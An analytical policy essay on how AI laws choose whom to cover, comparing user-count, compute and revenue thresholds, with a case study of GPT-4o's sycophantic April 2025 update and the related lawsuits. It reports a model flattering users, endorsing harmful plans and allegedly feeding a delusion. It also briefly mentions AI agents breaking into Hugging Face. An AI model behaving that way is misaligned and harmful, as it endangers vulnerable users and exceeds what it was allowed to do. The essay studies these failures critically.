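The right threshold depends on what the duty costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose a duty costs each company C dollars a year. If a service has N users, a fraction r of them suffer serious harm each year, the duty prevents a share e of those cases, and society values preventing one case at V dollars, then the duty is worth its cost when

N × r × e × V > C, or N > C ÷ (r × e × V).

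The following break-even points use invented numbers. They assume that each duty prevents a tenth of the cases of serious harm and that preventing one case is worth $1 million.

| Duty and yearly cost | One user in 5,000 seriously harmed each year | One user in a million seriously harmed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol, $2,000 | 100 users | 20,000 users |
| Full risk assessment, $50,000 | 2,500 users | 500,000 users |

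The higher risk level might represent a companion app with many lonely users, and the lower one a general search tool. The threshold for the same assessment should then be 200 times lower for the companion app. China and California both use the type of service as a rough proxy for the risk per user, which is why very low thresholds can make sense for companion apps but not for all AI services. The risk per user is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, so the results are only rough estimates.

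The same reasoning supports different thresholds for different duties. A crisis protocol costs little enough to require of almost every company, while an audit is justified only for a chatbot with more users. Adam's Law roughly follows this pattern, but it uses revenue, which is a poor substitute for the number of users. A free app with 20 million teenage users and $50 million in revenue would not need an audit until 2032, while a huge company would need one for an experimental chatbot with 3,000 users. A threshold based on the number of children using the chatbot would fit the purpose better.

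Start-ups have a fair complaint about fixed costs, since $50,000 is 1 per cent of the example company's revenue but negligible for OpenAI. A legislator can reduce those costs without exempting small companies altogether. Adam's Law lets an operator assess comparable chatbots together, or reuse an assessment done for another law if it is similar enough.

Penalties can also rise with the number of people affected, without a user-count threshold. Under Adam's Law, a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or up to $15,000 if the violation was intentional. A negligent violation that affects ten children could cost an operator $50,000, and one that affects 10,000 could cost $50 million. China's maximum fine of 200,000 yuan does not rise with the number of people harmed.

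Such penalties deter only companies that expect enforcement. California relies heavily on prosecutors and on lawsuits by users, who may not realise that a chatbot's operator has broken the law. No case under SB 243 seems to have attracted news coverage so far. The state's attorney general has until January 2028 to set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. Until then, a small operator without a protocol may go unnoticed unless one of its users comes to harm.

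## US frontier laws: compute combined with revenue

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, combines training compute with revenue to decide which developers have the most obligations. It uses a revenue figure of $500 million, which Adam's Law later used too. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern as SB 53, and none of the three laws counts users.

### California's two tests

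SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that this term means anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

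The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so it covers the training that teaches a model to reason. The law does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU includes. A frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute itself, so a company that slightly adapts somebody else's frontier model does not qualify.

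Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes, a short one | Yes, including risk assessments |
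| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Assessments of risk from the company's internal use of its frontier models | No | Yes |

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the law provides little enforcement of smaller developers' duties.

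The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers must say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standards for doing so. A large developer with a weak framework could therefore comply by publishing and following it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A developer that operates in both New York and California will in practice have to meet New York's deadline, which is usually twelve days shorter.

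Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster described it that month, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Both states appear to use California's compute and revenue figures.

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But an audit costs far more than publishing a document, and it could show whether a company follows its own framework. The choice of trigger therefore matters more in Illinois than in California. Even for California, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

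### What revenue measures

Revenue mainly measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. A firm that earns $500 million a year can afford security staff and outside evaluators, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to. Revenue is also easy to check, since companies must already report it to tax authorities.

Revenue is a rough guide to how many people use a product. A company that sells subscriptions at $20 a month reaches $500 million a year with about 2.1 million subscribers. A free chatbot that earned $2 per user a year from advertising would need 250 million users to match that.

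California counts gross revenue from every source, including affiliates. A car maker that trained a frontier model would be a large developer even if the model earned nothing, and a rich company cannot avoid the test by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. But an independent laboratory funded by investors can stay below the $500 million threshold for years. A company whose revenue rises quickly, from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, also keeps the lighter duties until the end of 2027.

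Anthropic (2026) would cover investor-funded laboratories by counting spending as well as revenue. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government, applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a lower threshold than SB 53's. The developers must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier paper, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, had floated a lower revenue threshold of about $100 million.

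### Three invented companies

In a hypothetical example, the developer with 300 million weekly users offers its chatbot for free and earns $400 million a year from advertising. The developer with thirty client organisations charges each of them $10 million, for a total of $300 million. A third company earns $5 billion and trains its models unusually efficiently. They match the best in the world, but none has needed more than 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

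| | Popular chatbot | Developer with thirty clients | Efficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Annual revenue, all from AI | $400 million | $300 million | $5 billion |
| Annual AI research spending | $600 million | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

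SB 53 imposes its full duties on none of these developers. The result is hardest to defend for the efficient developer, which has both the capability that worries legislators and the money to comply. The developer with thirty clients must report incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model, but it doesn't need a risk framework. If it kept its best model entirely in-house, it wouldn't have to publish a report on that model.

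Google and OpenAI have far more than $500 million in revenue and have very probably trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so California's revenue and compute tests cover the best-known developers.

The popular chatbot could come under Anthropic's proposal by earning another $100 million or so from advertising, with no change in its model or its audience. But this would do little about bad advice, because Anthropic limits the duties to four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. SB 53 similarly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A fault that seriously harms 300 users a year in 300 separate conversations does not meet that definition. Revenue may loosely follow audience size, but these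 laws do not use it to address harms that come from a large audience.

### Anthropic's compute figures

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed with McCandlish that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them could have wrongly placed some Claude models above the threshold.

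The disclosed figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion that cites a clarification by McCandlish. SB 53's count also includes reinforcement learning, so the two are comparable.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under California's law. Kaplan's statement covers most of its models but not all, and according to a reply in the LessWrong discussion, the largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. One such model is enough to bring the company under the law, and its revenue makes it a large developer.

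SB 53 covers Anthropic, but the framework it requires has to apply only to the company's frontier models, and a transparency report is due only when the company releases a new one. If a large developer releases ten models in a year and two of them take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the law requires reports on only those two, even if one of the other eight is better at finding software flaws than either of them. A company can voluntarily publish the same information about its other models, but the state could not penalise it for stopping.

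The wording also treats old and new companies differently. A developer that "has trained" a frontier model seems to remain a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. A newcomer using today's more efficient methods could reach the same capabilities without ever training a model that large, so the law might never apply to it.

SB 53 sets further conditions for reporting incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a compute threshold. But most of the law's categories of critical incident also require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the break-in reportable.

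### Moving the line, or measuring something else

The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's clear scope but predicts that the fixed threshold will become outdated, and says algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ almost four and a half years from now.

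In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a much faster rate of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same tenfold fall would take only about 15 months. If they are right, a legislature that cut the threshold to 10²⁵ at the start of 2027 would have the same problem again by the spring of 2028.

Lowering the compute threshold is easier when a law also considers a company's revenue or budget. Heim and Koessler objected that a lower threshold would cover start-ups and academics. Anthropic's proposal exempts those developers unless they also have very large revenues or budgets, so the compute threshold can be low enough to include efficient models from rich companies. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ would affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He acknowledges that he cannot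 see his competitors' figures, which most laboratories keep secret.

McCandlish also wants regulation to take account of what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's article is about how to measure what models can do. It responds to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's pretraining loss over time and proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve too and wants to work on shared measures.

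Loss has an advantage over compute because better algorithms reduce it even when the number of operations stays the same. It can also help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan nevertheless finds three drawbacks to using loss as a limit and says a complete system would have to mitigate them. One is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to write code or break into a computer.

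A legal threshold based on loss would also be hard to set, because loss depends on the text that a model has to predict, and OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own code. The law would need a common set of texts that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret. Pachocki's limits would determine when a leading laboratory must slow down, but legislators would still have to decide which companies the law should cover.

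Direct tests of capability are the main alternative. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) want the government to learn to measure frontier models with a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines results from many benchmarks, and they would add private ones to make the score harder to game. Kaplan also tracks this index alongside loss. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a capability threshold may eventually have to replace or supplement the compute figure, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

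### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the whole company, because a law that applies to individual models can fail to cover the theft of algorithmic secrets and the misuse of unreleased models.

Estimates of Anthropic's spending strengthen their argument. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million, or about 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest may go to experiments and to serving customers. A threshold for one training run is therefore a poor measure of the size of Anthropic's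 operations, but the company's budget is a clear sign that it is a leading developer.

The more demanding safety proposals of 2026 also make sense only as rules for companies. For example, Lifland and colleagues suggest that developers should have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work whose code and results they publish. They want to slow the use of AI to build better AI. An auditor could check those shares for a company but not for a single model.

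Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that a company trigger misses small developers with dangerous models, and efficiency gains have made this weakness more serious. If frontier models take less compute than outsiders believed, organisations with much smaller budgets can build them. Two commenters in the LessWrong discussion similarly expect international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters to work less well than their designers hoped. These are informal comments, and one reply argues that the most dangerous capabilities may still need 10²⁶ operations or more. But whatever the exact number is, a trigger based on spending would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

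A company trigger can also cover too much. A developer that spends $2 billion a year may release dozens of small models that are no more dangerous than those of exempt start-ups, and running a full set of tests on each would waste money. Anthropic's framework uses spending to decide which companies must report, but partly avoids this problem by requiring only one risk report on the whole company every six months. A company must write a separate document only when it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four risk areas, or has materially weaker safeguards.

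Accounting would cause disputes too. Companies use the same chips for research and for customers, so a firm with research spending close to $1 billion could classify some experiments as customer service. Gross revenue is harder to adjust this way, which is an argument for using both figures, as Anthropic does.

### What federal proposals would change

Congress has not replaced the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt, or override, state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November, Trahan published an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had developed with Obernolte. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe it as setting a federal floor and adding a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems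 that improve themselves.

Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it in October. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill translated the June framework into legislative language. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The dispute was more about what the government could do to a developer than about which developers to cover.

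Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The June framework is still Anthropic's most detailed public answer to the question of who should owe these duties, and McCandlish repeated its figure of 10²⁵ operations four days after the essay appeared.

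Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A federal law with a narrow trigger and broad preemption could leave some developers with no duties. For example, if Congress covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue and overrode every state law on frontier models, the developer with thirty clients would fall below the federal threshold and also lose its duties under SB 53.

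Preemption could also reach the laws on widely used products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, opposes broad preemption for frontier models but is open to it for content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. California's companion chatbot laws fall under child safety and apply to services of any size. A federal replacement with a revenue test could exempt the companion app with 80,000 users.

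The political conditions may soon change. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. California is also considering tougher duties, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, which Governor Newsom recommended in November 2026. If the state applied these duties using SB 53's current definitions, the efficient developer in the example would escape them too.

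The White House has so far dealt with named companies instead of setting thresholds. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are voluntary. Naming companies makes clear who is covered, but a new developer is added only if the government notices it and the company agrees.

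## GPT-4o: harm from an ordinary model with hundreds of millions of users

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the damage a single incident could do, so it leaves out harms that happen to one person at a time. Users and bereaved families have blamed GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, for delusions and deaths that followed separate private conversations.

GPT-4o was no longer among the most capable models by then. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024, and the company's o1 models, released later that year, did far better on difficult science and mathematics questions. But a huge number of people used GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to an OpenAI post that Longterm Wiki has archived.

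### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

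OpenAI could see that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the flattering version was in use for four or five days.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

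OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
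| A/B test on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance and had run a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab on the psychosocial effects of chatbots, but it did not yet use any of this work in its release decisions. OpenAI went ahead with the release on good quantitative results despite a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

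A small A/B test is also unlikely to reveal a rare harm. Suppose 100,000 people use the old version for a week and another 100,000 use the new one. Based on a rate OpenAI estimated later that year, about 150 people in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the old version gave three of them bad answers and the new one gave six, the difference could easily be due to chance. Across 500 million users, the same difference in rates would mean 15,000 more people getting a bad answer every week.

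### Experiments on flattery

An A/B test meant to detect sycophancy can instead favor the more sycophantic model, because people like sycophancy. The best evidence for this is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026).

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that on average they did so 49 per cent more often than people. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent.

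Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested what such answers do to people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people would think they were wrong, and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either critical or about as flattering as leading commercial models.

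| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Effect of flattery on feeling "in the right" | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Effect on willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

These percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the live chat, for example, flattery lowered willingness to apologise or make amends by about half a point. In messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery.

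Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label made flattery significantly less persuasive. The effects held after the researchers accounted for participants' age, personality and attitudes to AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, so this harm seems to follow Rose's pattern of a small risk spread over a whole population.

The participants nonetheless rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more inclined to use the same chatbot again. A more sycophantic model would therefore tend to do better in OpenAI's A/B test.

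The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, but included no neutral chatbot and no group that talked to a friend or to nobody. We therefore don't know whether ChatGPT leaves people less willing to apologise than they would have been without it. The experiments measured what people intended to do straight after one conversation, not what they did later, and the effect was smallest in the most realistic setting. All participants lived in the United States. Still, the experiments randomly assigned people to comparison groups, so they are much better evidence of cause and effect than anything known about the more serious harms.

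### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. California's Adam's Law is named after him. Other plaintiffs filed seven more suits on 6 November. Five of the eight cases concern people aged 16 to 48 who died, and the other three concern people who say ChatGPT led them into delusions.

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined these and four later cases into one proceeding (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The lawyers who requested this wrote that the plaintiffs in all eight original cases allege harm from GPT-4o in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs blame its sycophancy, a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a design that kept conversations going. Because the flattering update lasted only a few days, much of the alleged harm probably involved versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI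 considered acceptable.

One of the added cases involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who murdered his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that plaintiffs in a related suit allege the chatbot had validated his belief that she was spying on him. If that is right, the harm extended to someone who took no part in the conversations and would not appear in a count of users.

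The litigation has since spread well beyond GPT-4o. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They cite sycophancy as evidence that it tried to make users dependent, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

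These are all allegations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgement, because the cases involve many circumstances that the first filings often leave out. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

A verdict for the plaintiffs would establish what happened to one person. Legislators couldn't infer from it how common such cases are, because some users of any product this popular will die by suicide whatever the product does.

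### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates the percentage of users who show certain signs in a given week. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
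|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap. Multiplying by 52 wouldn't give a reliable yearly figure either, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

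By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI's update that month contained no new estimates. If the percentages stayed the same, the first two rows of the table would now represent at least 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

### Why these numbers are not attributable harm

OpenAI's figures measure prevalence, meaning how common something is among users, not attributable harm, which is harm that would not have happened without the model. The 560,000 in the table is therefore not an estimate of how many people developed psychosis because of ChatGPT.

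Part of the difference comes from detection error. OpenAI explains that its system has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the people flagged, even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users really had signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector found 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 3 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 wrongly. The total would match the table's 560,000, but 43 per cent of those flagged would be false alarms. The detector would also miss 80,000 real cases. OpenAI's post does not give its error rates, so we can't correct the estimate.

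People also had psychosis and suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed. To find the excess among users, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT show the same signs. If their rate were 0.06 per cent a week, the excess would be 0.01 percentage points, or 80,000 people. If it were 0.08 per cent, users would show these signs slightly less often than non-users. OpenAI's estimates have no such comparison group, and one would be hard to construct because OpenAI looks for the signs in ChatGPT conversations, which non-users don't have. A simple comparison could also mislead, since people who are lonely or unwell may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

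Finally, the estimates count what users wrote, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Someone who mentions a plan for suicide and then calls a crisis line on ChatGPT's advice is in the same row of the table as someone whose plan ChatGPT encouraged. The conversations may have saved some of these users' lives.

OpenAI studied the replies separately. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of them and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. This is evidence that GPT-4o handled such conversations worse than it needed to. But the figures measure relative improvement on difficult conversations, and two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The new model scored 91 per cent on an automated test of conversations about self-harm and suicide. The remaining 9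 per cent can't be multiplied by 1.2 million users to estimate the number of bad answers a week, because OpenAI picked test cases that were likely to go wrong.

Counting deaths directly would avoid many of these problems, but the effect could be far too small to detect. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which would be 80,000 of 800 million users. A chatbot that raised the rate by 1 per cent would cause 800 more deaths a year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, or a fall of the same size, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a one-year trial would need about 1.6 billion people with the chatbot and as many without it. Detecting even a 20 per cent rise, or 16,000 more deaths a year, would take more than four million people in each group.

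A regulator can still use the estimates to measure exposure, because they show roughly how many users are in crisis. If an update caused ChatGPT to mishandle one in a thousand of the conversations in which people show signs of planning suicide, it would fail roughly 1,200 people a week. A companion app with 80,000 users and the same share of people in crisis would have 120 such users in total, though its share might well be higher.

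### Whether any safety duty would have caught it

There is a good case that the April update was a plain design failure that any competent safety rule would have prevented, whether user numbers or capability triggered the rule. A chatbot shouldn't praise starvation, however many users it has. OpenAI's own rules already discouraged sycophancy, and the company recognised the problem within two days of the full release and then added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

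But OpenAI was already doing much of what a typical safety law for advanced models requires. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for misuse by malicious users, and OpenAI also checked whether potential frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A law based on dangerous capabilities would have required more such tests, and GPT-4o could have passed them all while telling people whatever they wanted to hear.

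It is also unclear whether a capability trigger would have applied. The update changed GPT-4o's personality, not its dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training compute is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The EU's Code of Practice, published three months after the incident, covers harmful manipulation, but a developer might not think to check for unintended flattery under that heading.

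OpenAI's more capable models may even have been safer for people in distress. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, because it had found in testing that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A regulator that focused on the most capable models would have been scrutinizing the ones that handled these conversations better.

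Tests of what a model can do by itself also miss harms that develop through its exchanges with a particular person. A reassuring answer that may be harmless on its own is harmful when it is the hundredth given to someone with a growing delusion. OpenAI has since created tests based on long, difficult conversations. In a later post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that recognising risks that emerge only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages.

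Lawsuits are another possible answer, since liability does not depend on a compute threshold or a user count. They give companies a reason to prevent deaths, but they come after the harm and require someone to bring a claim. Nobody will sue a company because its chatbot made them a little less willing to apologise to their sister. If chatbots do have that effect on millions of people, only a duty to look for it in advance is likely to reveal it.

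### What a reach trigger would have added

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users worldwide when OpenAI released the update, so a trigger that counted all of them would very probably have applied already. But ChatGPT would not have met the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's published EU figure, which covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, was about 41.3 million a month for the six months to March 2025.

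The effect of a reach trigger would have depended on the duties attached to it. A duty to assess only important changes might have failed. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so it could have decided in good faith that no assessment was necessary. X left Grok out of its risk reports under a rule of that kind. OpenAI concluded from the incident that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". For a product with hundreds of millions of users, a law could require a short set of behavioural tests, including tests for sycophancy, before every update to the default model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require such audits before release, using measurements like theirs.

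A law could also require companies to release updates in stages. OpenAI released this one to all users within two days. If it had started with 1 per cent of users and waited a week, about 5 million people would have had the flattering version instead of 500 million. The flattery was so obvious that those users would very probably have complained just as quickly.

Staged releases would also help supply the missing comparison group. Suppose a company gives an update to 5 million randomly chosen users and compares them with 5 million who keep the old version. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 7,500 people in each group would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If the update raised that number by 5 per cent, the first group would have 375 more, while chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about 240. With 100,000 people in each group, the same rise would be only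 seven or eight people, too few to distinguish from chance.

False alarms would matter less in such a comparison, because they should be about equally common in both groups unless the update changes how people express themselves. The comparison would measure the effect of the update, not of ChatGPT as a whole, and would cover only what people tell the chatbot. It would also be an experiment on vulnerable people, so a company would need a rule for stopping early. But companies already run A/B tests on their users, and this would add a check for harm to the usual measurements of what people like. Only a service with a very large number of users can run such a comparison, which is a reason to base the duty on how many people use a model.

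Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed that the model felt wrong, but the company gave more weight to the A/B test. An outside auditor with access to both the testers' concerns and the test results might have helped by asking why nobody had measured sycophancy. The release might still have gone ahead, since the auditor would have seen the same encouraging numbers.

### The users who stayed

GPT-4o's last months in ChatGPT show a weakness in counting users by model. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some paying subscribers said they preferred its warmth and needed more time to adjust. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

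If the same share applied to the 159 million people in the EU who used ChatGPT's search function each month, GPT-4o had about 160,000 daily users there. Röttger and colleagues expected a trigger based on a model's own users to be in the millions, so their scheme would have stopped covering GPT-4o well before OpenAI retired it. Yet some of the remaining users were strongly attached to it. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users who were trying to recreate the model.

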